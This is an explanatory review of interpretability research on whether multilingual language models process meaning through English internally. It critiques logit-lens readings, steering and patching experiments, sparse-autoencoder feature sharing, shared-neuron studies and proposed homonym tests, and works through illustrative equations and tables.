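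Across all six languages, the average of the others matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. For Bengali it was worse in every model. Liu and colleagues also removed from each language's vector $v$ the part that points along the average $m$ of the others, where both have length 1:

$$r = v - (v \cdot m)\,m$$

They scaled the remainder $r$ back to full length and steered with it. It did worse than the original vector in all 24 combinations, so much of the effect comes from the part that the languages share. The remainder still often raised the rate above that of unsteered text, so a language-specific part may also contribute.

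The experiment also suggests that a model's skill in a language is a poor guide to how useful its vectors are. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in the other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, against 6.7 for German vectors. Yet steering hardly worked when this model was writing Bengali, and even an explicit request for a figure of speech succeeded only 20.8 per cent of the time. Part of the 12-point gap between Bengali and German vectors arises because the Bengali average leaves out Bengali, the hardest language to steer. Based on the average gain for each output language, this accounts for about 4 points.

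This experiment differs from the topic experiment because figures of speech are a matter of style. The vectors may also reflect the kind of text the examples came from, which differed between languages. An average of vectors for the wrong figures of speech also raised the rate. Equal length doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, so the test with matched accuracy would still be worth running on topic words.

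*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests that the answer may vary between models. It compares vectors pooled from several languages with single-language vectors for steering sentiment in 11 languages. Pooling helped most consistently in Gemma-3, including for Hausa and Sundanese. In Llama-3.2, it helped with Icelandic and Estonian but wasn't enough for Javanese or Sundanese.

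### Mixing two languages, and the averaging result

Schut and colleagues also tested whether a fact has the same representation in two languages. They took the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch and mixed them in different proportions. If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of Dutch is

$$\alpha\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

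If two languages share a representation of a fact, the model should name the right city for any mixture of the two, while the language of its answer should depend on $\alpha$. Schut and colleagues tested this on pairs drawn from all five languages and accepted the right city in either language of the pair. Accuracy usually stayed between the levels for the two unmixed languages, which supports a shared representation. All four models were most likely to answer in English, which the researchers take as further evidence that the representation space is centred on English.

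But a preference for English in the last layers would have the same effect. Suppose the score for answering in each language rises by $k$ times its share of the mixture, and English gets a fixed bonus $b$. The model then answers in English whenever

$$b + (1-\alpha)k > \alpha k, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad \alpha < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2k}$$

With a bonus of $0.4k$, the mixture has to be more than 70 per cent Dutch before the answer is in Dutch, even though nothing about Ottawa is English. Such a bonus is plausible, since Schut and colleagues note that models often switch to English when addressed in other languages, and they didn't correct for this. Gemma also preferred German to French and French to Dutch, which looks more like a general ranking of output languages than a sign that facts are stored in English.

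An even mixture of two languages is a small version of the averaging test by Dumas and colleagues, in which the model still wrote the right concept when given states averaged over five language pairs. Schut and colleagues say their steering results contest that work's conclusion, because English vectors shouldn't steer better than others in a universal space. They suggest that a model may encode a concept in a universal form without using that form when it writes, or that open-ended writing differs from tasks with a one-word answer. The first explanation applies to lens readings but is harder to apply to the averaging test, where the inserted states changed what the model wrote.

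The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because a model could produce both whether its shared space is English-like or universal. The averaging test shows that states from different languages have enough in common for the model to use their average. A model with an English-like shared state would also pass this test, since the test doesn't require every language to contribute equally. Steering could be unequal even in a universal space if some vectors are more accurate than others.

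The studies also tested different models and compared different things. Dumas and colleagues inserted averages of whole states, while Schut and colleagues added topic vectors from one language at a time. Their results would conflict if, in the same model, English topic vectors still worked better than vectors from other languages matched for accuracy and length, while whole states from English prompts worked no better than equally accurate states from other languages.

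## Features, neurons and circuits shared between languages

Patching and steering change many things in a hidden state at once. A state for "book" can contain the concept, the target language and the grammar of the sentence, and copying the state copies all of them. Several groups have therefore divided models into smaller parts and checked whether the same parts are active in different languages. These methods don't read hidden states through the vocabulary, so the positions of the English tokens can't bias their results, though the text that researchers use to find the parts still can.

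The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. It approximates each state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give the feature a label such as "plural noun". Single neurons are harder to label, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things.

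### Tense, number and gender

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of each model. For each language and each grammatical concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from a sentence's hidden states. The sentences came from an annotated collection in the 23 languages that Aya supports.

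For every probe, they estimated which 32 features had the most influence on its decision, and compared the lists for different languages by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap reached 50 per cent for some concepts, which means about 21 features in common between two lists of 32. One feature was on the lists of all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The overlap between languages in Llama, which Meta trained mostly on English, was about the same as in Aya.

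Two random lists of features would almost never overlap. Lists for different concepts are a better baseline, because some features may influence any probe, whatever it detects. The multilingual features for different concepts overlapped by 13.9 per cent on average, and by 40.6 per cent for masculine and singular, which many words mark together (French "il" is both). So where the overlap between languages is highest, most of it seems to be specific to the concept.

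The researchers then removed features and retested the probes. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all of these features lowered performance on Llama to 61 per cent on average, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64 per cent, so they conclude that a small set of widely shared features accounts for most of the performance. But they had ranked the features by the strength of their effect as well as by the number of languages, so removing the top quarter would lower performance a lot even if sharing played no part.

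The removal also shows only what a probe needs to detect a plural, and the model may use something else to write one. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features had a large effect on the probes but little effect on the output, so they tested single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They held one feature at a multiple of its highest normal value. This was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without changing the other two. For some concepts, one feature wasn't enough. They also had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model write nonsense.

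*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer. The researchers learned interventions on syntax from one language, and these also worked in other languages, clearly better than control interventions did.

A model that uses the same feature for French and German tense doesn't have a separate grammar for each language, which is evidence against the language-specific view. But the shared feature could still be an English one, because English also has a past tense and a plural. Gender would be a better test, because English nouns have no grammatical gender. If the gender feature common to 15 languages distinguished French "la lune" from "le soleil", it couldn't come from an English-like representation of the two words. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the common language of these models consists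 of concepts, probably with a bias towards the way English handles them.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced whole circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features that can each contribute to several later layers. An error term corrects for the difference between the replacement and the original model.

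The researchers can then calculate, for one prompt at a time, how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. This gives an attribution graph, in which features are the nodes and contributions are the edges. They remove the minor nodes, group features with related meanings, and test the graph by changing those features in the original model. For example, when Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

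The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had a common core, in which features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features, specific to one language, detected the prompt's language and helped select a word in that language. They then replaced one part of the circuit at a time.

| Part | Replacement | Answer |
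|---|---|---|
| Operation | "opposite" becomes "synonym" | another word for "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Word | "small" becomes "hot" | a word for "cold", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | the prompt's language becomes another of the three | the opposite of "small", in the new language |

Each replacement left the other two parts working. The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The patching results showed that the model can use a concept averaged over several languages, and these replacements show that the operation is separable as well.

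Two studies of other models find a similar separation between language and meaning. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, which investigates why models sometimes switch languages mid-answer, identifies one process that maintains the target language and another that represents meaning. Harrasse and colleagues found that the output language of their small models depends partly on a few very active features in the last layers. By changing these features, they could suppress one language and substitute another.

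Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features that were active on whole paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did. The gap between the two models was largest for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Two models are too few to show that size is the cause, since the larger one may also have learned from more text in each language.

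In an informal follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that English and French versions of a text share more features the longer the text is. To check whether longer texts were simply collecting more stray activations, they compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs with their translations. The last sentences overlapped more, whereas stray activations alone would have made the overlap equal. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. The model seems to build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, so experiments with single words and short sentences may underestimate how much languages share.

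### Shared concepts with English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude's middle-layer features are multilingual but that English is still privileged. The privilege lies in the connections from these shared features to the output. For example, the features for largeness have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese words, which depend more on additional features for expressing largeness in that language.

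Suppose the shared features add 3 to the score of "large" and 1 to the score of "grand", whatever the language of the prompt. In a French prompt, the French features later add another 4 to "grand". If these are the only two candidates, the probabilities develop like this:

| Point in the computation | Score of "large" | Score of "grand" | Leading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features only | 3 | 1 | "large", 88% |
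| After the French features | 3 | 5 | "grand", 88% |

A lens reading taken between the two points would show the English word, even though the model has used the same concept features as it would for a Chinese prompt. This is case A, where the lens decodes a language-neutral state as English because the English token vector contains more of the concept. The graphs suggest that something similar happens in a real model.

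English as a default output would also explain why Schut and colleagues' models tended to answer in English when given a mixture of two languages. It doesn't explain why English topic vectors steered Dutch sentences better than Dutch vectors did, because a stronger connection to an English word doesn't help a model write the Dutch word.

The antonym circuit is one example from one model. The researchers say their graphs give them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can't explain why the model used information from one word and not another. If the prompt's language affects that choice, the graph wouldn't show it.

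### Neurons that every language needs

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, worked with the model's own parameters, which avoids the need for a trained dictionary. They define a neuron as one row or column of a parameter matrix. It counts as related to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output vector by more than a threshold for every sentence in that language. With $N_\ell$ for the neurons related to language $\ell$, the shared and exclusive neurons are

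$$N_{\text{shared}} = \bigcap_{\ell} N_\ell, \qquad N_{\text{exclusive}}^{\ell} = N_\ell \setminus N_{\text{shared}}$$

They applied this to 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,000 sentences each in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. Shared neurons made up roughly 0.3 per cent of a model, and so did the neurons exclusive to each language. Switching off either group badly damaged the model's ability to predict text, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference.

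Shared neurons were more important in newer models. In older models, such as the Qwen1.5 series, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons did far more damage than switching off the exclusive ones, often by several orders of magnitude. The number of shared neurons also grew relative to the exclusive ones, roughly in step with scores on multilingual tests. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought that isn't tied to any language.

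The definition of "exclusive" makes this trend hard to interpret. A neuron that matters in five of the six languages isn't in $N_{\text{shared}}$, so the formula counts it as exclusive to each of the five. Suppose a neuron matters in every language except Swahili, and the next generation of the model learns Swahili well enough that the neuron matters there too. The formula then counts it as shared, although nothing has changed between the other five languages. Some of the trend may therefore only show that newer models cover Thai and Swahili better.

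The "orders of magnitude" are also partly a result of how Chen and colleagues measure damage. They use the increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.3, or a perplexity of about 10. Switching off one group of neurons raises the loss to 4.6, and switching off another raises it to 9.2. The second increase in loss is three times the first, but perplexity rises by about 90 in the first case and almost 10,000 in the second.

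A neuron can also be essential in every language without being involved in thought. For example, neurons that produce the signals Llama-2 needs to handle surplus attention would probably count as both shared and very important. To connect shared neurons with reasoning, one would have to show that switching them off harms reasoning more than it harms a task like copying a sentence.

Chen and colleagues trained different groups of neurons on general text and tested the models on school mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, training only the exclusive neurons raised the score by an average of 4.0 points, while training random neurons lowered it by 0.6. They say this is because the shared neurons of an advanced model have little left to learn. But training the exclusive neurons helped the two smaller Llama models about as much, by 3.6 and 4.2 points, though their shared neurons were supposedly less developed.

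### The same arithmetic problem in six languages

A model that solves a sum correctly in German and in Chinese may use the same features for both or a separate set for each. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using 250 school problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five small models wrote out their reasoning in each language. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states from only those problems that a model had solved in all six languages.

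Their autoencoders allow exactly 128 active features at each position. The researchers matched positions by their distance from the end of the reasoning and counted how many of the 128 were active in both languages. Two random sets would share 1 to 1.6 per cent of their features. The last column of the table is the number of hidden states used for training divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Features shared between languages | Problems solved in all six | Training states per layer |
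|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 137 | 122,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 151 | 252,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 202 | 387,000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 63 | 59,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 60 | 46,000 |

Sharing between languages varied widely among models of similar size, and it was no greater in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. In both Qwen models, sharing increased towards the later layers.

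Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether the shared features are interchangeable between languages. While a model processed, for example, the French solution to a problem, they replaced the values of its shared features with those from the German solution. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed per swapped feature. If the features have the same function in both languages, the change should be small. With ordinary autoencoders, the change was smaller in five of the seven layers they checked than when the values came from a different problem.

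Gemma was one of the exceptions. It shares about 90 per cent of its features whatever the problem, so a donor from another problem hardly differs from the right one. Gemma's high figure is therefore weak evidence about arithmetic. Much of it probably comes from features that are active in almost any worked solution.

Llama's low figure is also doubtful. The two models with the least sharing had by far the fewest training states per layer, from which their autoencoders had to learn 12,288 features. An autoencoder trained on so little data may miss general features that the model has. The study also has only one solution per problem in each language. Two English solutions to the same problem would also differ in wording, and they might share few features at a fixed distance from the end. Without comparing solutions in the same language, it is unclear how much of the difference between German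 and French solutions comes from the language.

The most consistently shared features marked the ends of sentences, steps in the reasoning, or phrases that introduce an answer. The strongest appeared mostly where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, rather than in the middle of the calculation. There the model is about to write markup that is the same in all six languages, which makes features easier to share. The study is evidence that models use some of the same features to organise a solution in different languages, but it offers much less evidence about the arithmetic itself.

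*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) looks for the parameters that matter for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi. The parameters for different languages overlap most in the intermediate layers and become more language-specific in later ones. This fits the usual picture of shared middle layers better than the rising curve in Qwen does, perhaps because the method isn't tied to the last stretch before the answer. The parameters for mathematics in English seem to form a more distributed and resilient circuit than those for the other languages. A model could therefore calculate better in English without translating other languages into it.

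Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, which they rewarded for representing the same problem similarly in all languages. This raised the geometric similarity between languages at nearly every layer of every model. The gain was largest in Llama, yet the shared features became more interchangeable in only 7 of its 17 layers, and in Gemma they became less interchangeable in all 16. Similarity between hidden states, which several studies in this debate rely on, is therefore weak evidence that a model can use one state in place of the other.

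### Dictionaries learned from English text

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on The Pile, which is mostly English text. An autoencoder learns the features that are useful most often, so it may have no separate feature for something that occurs mainly in French.

Suppose a model represents English plurals and French plurals by two different directions with a cosine of 0.8. An autoencoder that has seen almost only English learns the English direction $u$. If $w$ is the French direction, it represents a French plural as

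$$w = 0.8\,u + \epsilon, \qquad \|\epsilon\| = 0.6$$

The plural feature is now active in both languages and counts as shared. The part specific to French, 36 per cent of the squared length, is left in the error term. Trained on more French text, the same autoencoder might learn two features, and the measured sharing would fall although the model hadn't changed. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their autoencoders reproduce text in other languages well. This limits the problem, but the fit can be good on average and still poor for the part of a state that matters for French plurals.

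Harrasse and colleagues avoided this bias by training their transcoders on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so an English-biased dictionary can't be the whole reason for the shared middle layers they found. The circuits they found for determiners, words such as "the" and "a", were largely language-specific, as Schut and colleagues' lens readings had suggested.

A feature found in several languages also doesn't necessarily do the same thing in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for features that Gemma models use to begin a translation, in four combinations of source, target and instruction language. In Gemma 3, 206 features appeared consistently when the model translated from Chinese into Japanese with Chinese instructions, but only 22 appeared in all four combinations. The study separately tests whether a recurring feature still affects the output when the languages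 change.

The most useful addition to the dispute about English would be a feature dictionary trained on text without English. If its features for plurals or largeness also described Llama's English states well, there would be little reason to call those features English. The shared space would look centred on English if they instead described English states much worse than a dictionary trained on English describes French ones.

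## What has to be shown before a model can be said to think in English

Someone who says that Llama-2 thinks in English when it turns "fleur" into 花 could mean any of five things:

1. **Reading:** a lens decodes an English token from a middle layer.
2. **Nearness:** the hidden state is closer to English than a fair baseline predicts.
3. **English content:** the state contains something that belongs to the word "flower" and not only to the concept of a flower.
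4. **Use:** later layers use that English part to compute the answer.
5. **Need:** without the English part, the model wouldn't reach the answer.

If a model needs English content, it must use that content, and its states must contain it. A lens reading of English implies none of these claims. None of them implies the reading either, because a model could keep English content in directions that the lens barely detects.

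English tokens decoded while a model translates between two other languages show that English can be read from its internal states, but not that the model needs English to translate. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) takes such tokens to suggest that a model "operates internally in English", and compares this to translation systems that deliberately go through English and so need it for every answer. The paper also presents evidence of how well other languages align with English, which helps show how close their representations are to those of English.

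### The reading and the baseline

To establish a reading, researchers only have to name the model, lens, layer and position, and show that the English token ranks high there. The "fleur" prompt meets this standard.

Even a correct lens reading may not be a step in the translation. *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model OLMo translating English "bronchitis" into Chinese. The most probable token in the lens is "lung", and the paper concludes that the model reasons through such pivots. But if the state contained only the word "lung", the model couldn't distinguish bronchitis from pneumonia, so the state must contain more than the lens shows. The same could be true of "flower", even though that reading is a good translation.

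Measuring how near a hidden state is to English requires a baseline, because the token vectors alone can make English appear closest, as the earlier example of two states with one reading showed. A researcher could compare English with a language that is equally absent from the prompt, such as Spanish. This would mean averaging the hidden states from many prompts with English answers, doing the same for Spanish answers, and measuring which average is closer to the "fleur" state, without using the unembedding matrix. English states might be closest to every state, so the researcher would also need to measure how close they are to states from unrelated prompts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the "fleur" prompts.

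### One English word with several meanings

Testing for English content requires a case where an English word doesn't correspond to a single concept. For example, "spring" can mean the season, a metal coil or a place where water comes out of the ground. French has a separate word for each ("printemps", "ressort" and "source"), as does Chinese (春天, 弹簧 and 泉). A model that translates between the two languages through English words should sometimes confuse these meanings, while there is no particular reason to expect that confusion from a model that works with concepts.

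*One Homonym per Translation* (2019) explains which words suit the test. It proposes that homonyms, unrelated words with the same form, never share a translation. Italian translates "yard" as "iarda" when it means the unit of length, and as "cortile" or "giardino" when it means the area behind a house. Related senses of a word are less suitable, because another language may also use one word for both.

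"Flower" doesn't help here because it has hardly any unrelated second meaning. But one can keep the layout of the "fleur" prompt and ask for the Chinese translation of Italian "molla", which means a coil spring. A model that passes through the English word "spring" alone might answer 春天, which means the season.

The lens would probably show "spring" whichever view is right. Suppose a hidden state has one entry for the season and one for the coil. The vector for "spring" is (1, 1), because the token has both meanings. The Chinese word for the season has the vector (0.7, 0), and the Chinese word for the coil has (0, 0.7).

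| Middle-layer state | Score of "spring" | Score of the Chinese season word | Score of the Chinese coil word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of the season, (5, 0) | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Concept of the coil, (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Only the English word, (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

"Spring" has the same top score in every row, but the last row is the only one where the model no longer represents which meaning to translate, so it has to guess.

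A model could make some translation mistakes without pivoting through another language, so the test needs a control. German can serve as one because "Feder" means both a coil and a feather. If Llama-2 translates Italian "molla" (a coil spring) as the season far more often than as a feather, that suggests an English pivot rather than general confusion. A model trained mostly on German should show the opposite pattern. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) offers another suitable pair. English "mole" and Hindi "til" can both mean a skin blemish, but "mole" can also mean an animal and "til" a sesame seed.

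A real pivot through English can lose distinctions that English words don't make. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) studied an image generator that translates Russian prompts into English first, using prompts that covered 37 meanings English expresses with only 17 words. An unrequested meaning appeared in 50 per cent of the images, close to the 54 per cent expected from picking among each English word's meanings at random, so the translation had removed almost all the information about which meaning was intended.

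Wendler and colleagues suggested studying this kind of case in later work. They pointed to colexification, the use of one word for two concepts, which psychologists have linked to effects on human cognition. No published study seems to have run the test on hidden states.

### Studies of what models write

The closest study, *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, looks only at output. It used GPT-4o to translate the 100 English words with the most meanings in WordNet, a lexical database, into nine languages. Sixteen models then had to give five meanings for each translated word, with instructions in the same language as the word. Another model checked the answers against dictionaries and agreed with native speakers about 77 per cent of the time.

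On average, the share of invalid meanings ranged from 20 per cent for Apertus-70B to 41 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In one invented usage, someone pulls a horse's saddle with a "cravate". The French word means a necktie and doesn't cover this use, though English "tie" would. To see how often English could explain the mistakes, the researchers translated the Llama models' invalid meanings into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70 per cent were valid in English.

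The 70 per cent figure is high, but there is no control language to compare it with. The English words are on the list because they have so many meanings, so many guesses will match something in an English dictionary. One could check the invalid meanings given for the French words against the corresponding Italian words. If 60 per cent of them appeared in an Italian dictionary, English would account for much less than the 70 per cent suggests. Asking for exactly five meanings also guarantees mistakes, because even a perfect speaker of French would get three wrong for any word that has only two.

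The paper says its result doesn't prove a cause inside the model. A model could learn English-like usage from French web pages badly translated from English, and reproduce it without any English in its middle layers.

Other studies use words that two languages spell alike. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) gets its title from "selamat pagi", which means "good morning" in Indonesian but could mean "thank you, stingray" in Tagalog. The study puts such words into pairs of parallel sentences, one in each language, and tests whether models can pick the only sentence that makes sense. According to the review in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling*, models tend to prefer the meaning from the language with more training data.

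*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) found a similar imbalance. A model resolved 70 per cent of French, German and Spanish look-alikes in English sentences, but only 34 per cent of English look-alikes, where it had to rely on sentences in the other languages. In both studies the confusing word is in the prompt, so the model may be misreading it. "Molla" looks nothing like "spring", so a mix-up there would need another cause.

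### If the model makes no such mistakes

The absence of mix-ups would be weaker evidence than their presence, since a model may have a separate English-like state for each sense of a word. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared hidden states for different senses of the same word in three models. The states differed most in the middle layers, where Llama-2's English readings appear. The test can therefore detect a pivot that keeps only the word, but not one that also keeps its sense.

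Researchers could get further by comparing hidden states directly. Italian has "molla" for the coil, "primavera" for the season and "piuma" for a feather. With $h$ for the middle-layer state when the model translates each word into Chinese, let

$$D = \cos(h_{\text{molla}}, h_{\text{primavera}}) - \cos(h_{\text{molla}}, h_{\text{piuma}})$$

If the states contain a part for the English word "spring", "molla" and "primavera" share it, which raises $D$. In a model trained mostly on German, "molla" and "piuma" would share the part for "Feder", which lowers $D$. A coil might be closer in meaning to a feather than to a season, but that should affect $D$ about equally in both models. A consistent difference in $D$ between the models over many such triples would therefore be good evidence for content specific to the dominant language, even if neither model ever wrote a wrong word.

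Another approach is to test models on words that English lacks. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines a lexical gap as a concept with no single-word equivalent in a language, even if a phrase can express it. German "übermorgen" and Chinese 后天 both mean the day after tomorrow, for which everyday English has no single word. A model that works through English words has to use a phrase or the less precise "tomorrow", which might lead it to write 明天 ("tomorrow") instead of 后天. This mistake could have other causes, since the two Chinese words are close in meaning, so one would have to compare it with mistakes on similar concepts for which English does have a word.

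The English content of a multilingual model may also not be purely English. In the small bilingual models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the second language shifted English concepts more in the hidden states than in the token vectors. A search for English content that uses only token vectors could miss much of that change.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if the tests found English content in the "fleur" state, the later layers might not use it. Researchers have had the same problem with probes. A probe that can distinguish French from Spanish shows that the state contains enough information to separate them, but not that the model uses that information.

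Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, come close to equating the presence of language-specific information in a model with the model's use of it. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the states of each sentence, computed a centre for each language, and found the centre closest to each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99 per cent of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences were closest to their own language's centre. They call this clustering initial evidence that language-specific information "is relevant and used by the model".

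The clusters would look the same if the model never used that information. Suppose a sentence's state is the sum of a meaning $z_C$ and a language $z_\ell$ at right angles to each other, the form that Dumas and colleagues gave to independence. Since the sentences are translations, the average meaning $\bar z$ is the same for all three languages. The squared distance from a sentence in language $\ell$ to the centre of language $k$ is then

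$$\|z_C - \bar z\|^2 + \|z_\ell - z_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every centre, and the second is zero for the sentence's own language. Every sentence is therefore closest to the centre for its own language, although the meaning part is identical in all three languages. This remains true even if no later layer uses $z_\ell$.

Schut and colleagues explain their disagreement with Wendler and colleagues by distinguishing encoding from use, a distinction they credit to Brinkmann and colleagues. They suggest that Wendler and colleagues mostly studied how models encode concepts, while their own work is about how models generate text. But a lens reading shows only what we can decode, whether the model is writing one word or a whole sentence. The steering experiments by Schut and colleagues do test use, as does the patching by Dumas and colleagues, who point out that lens readings, probes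 and similarity measures aren't causal evidence. Still, a steering vector or a patched state contains the concept along with any English part, so we can't tell from its effect which of the two the later layers used.

One would have to remove the English part and leave the concept in place. Researchers call this kind of test amnesic probing: they erase a property from the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a unit vector $u$ represents the property, they replace each state with

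$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

In the "fleur" prompt, $u$ would be the direction of the English part, and researchers would measure how far the probability of 花 falls when they erase it. Erasing any direction can damage the model's output, so they would also erase random directions and the corresponding Spanish part. The results would suggest that English has a special role only if erasing the English part caused a larger drop than these other erasures.

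$u$ is hard to find. The average difference between English states and those of other languages gives a direction for English in general, but not for the word "flower". Italian pairs like "molla" and "primavera", which both translate to "spring", could help isolate what belongs to one English word. The published experiments on translation prompts don't separate $u$ from the concept, so they leave open whether Llama-2 uses it in producing 花.

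### Use without need

A model can use information it doesn't need. If erasing the English part lowered the probability of 花 from 90 to 60 per cent, the model would be using that part, but 花 would still be its answer. To show that the model needs the English part, researchers would have to show that it stops giving the right answer when that part is erased. They would also have to erase that part at every layer from the middle on, because a later layer might restore it from earlier positions.

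Scott and colleagues' work suggests caution about tests at a single layer. Their three models distinguished word senses equally well, but switching off the same layer had quite different effects across them. A failure after one such change may therefore reflect the layer chosen more than what the task requires.

A model may also need English for some words but not others. In *Semantic Pivots*, the lens sometimes shows a source word followed by its translation, with no pivot in between. The paper calls this co-occurrence behaviour and relates it to how often the two words appear together in training text. Llama-2 might likewise need an English step for a rare French word but not for "fleur".

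A model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English still shared its middle layers between languages, so this sharing doesn't generally require English. But Llama-2 may have come to depend on English, because it was trained mostly on English text.

### What "think" adds

The image generator in *Un-Doubling Diffusion* receives only the English translations of Russian prompts, but few people would say that it thinks in English. A system can therefore need English without thinking in it. Calling a model's computation thought is a further claim, and evidence about English can't support it.

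Philosophers usually treat a thought as an attitude towards a proposition, such as the belief that the answer is 花. A lens returns only tokens, such as "flower", which are not propositions. It could return "flower" for a state that represents what the last French word meant, what the answer should be, or which answer to avoid. To attribute a particular thought to the model, one would have to change the state and check whether the model's other answers change as they should if the state were that thought.

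Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a test of this kind. The model then answered questions about the passage's language as if the passage were French, but continued it in Spanish. The lens had therefore found something that functions like a belief in some tasks but not in others.

Thinking "in English" also implies more than using English words. People who say they think in English usually mean they talk to themselves in it, with grammar and word order. In the Llama and Aya models that Schut and colleagues studied, articles and prepositions seldom had an English reading, so the models would at most be thinking in English words.

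### Whether the loose usage does any harm

The phrase "it thinks in English" can still be defended. It is short, and many people who use it make clear what they mean. Zhong and colleagues define it by the lens probabilities, and a blog post about Schut and colleagues' paper, *do language models think in english*, puts "think" in quotation marks. Lens readings are also useful without any theory of thought. Bafna and colleagues used them to check whether a model that failed to write the target word had first found the right meaning in any language. The phrase also leads users to expect mistakes that sound like English, and the concept-spilling results suggest that models make many of them.

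The phrase causes trouble when other people build on it. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites Wendler and colleagues for the possibility that models use English as a pivot, which it explains as "an intermediate language through which information is processed". It doesn't mention that Wendler and colleagues took the pivot to be one of meaning, not words. The paper warns terminologists that a model may invent terms by translating literally from English, or impose English-speaking countries' concepts on a field that another language divides up differently. Both warnings are sensible, but they call for different remedies. A list of approved terms would help against literal translations, but would do little if the model already had those terms and arranged them according to English concepts.

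The phrase "thinks in English" can also mislead people about how to prompt a model. Schut and colleagues cite a finding that models perform better when told to translate a question into English first, and consider it consistent with an English-centred space. But someone who took the phrase literally would expect little benefit from that instruction, because the model would already be translating the question.
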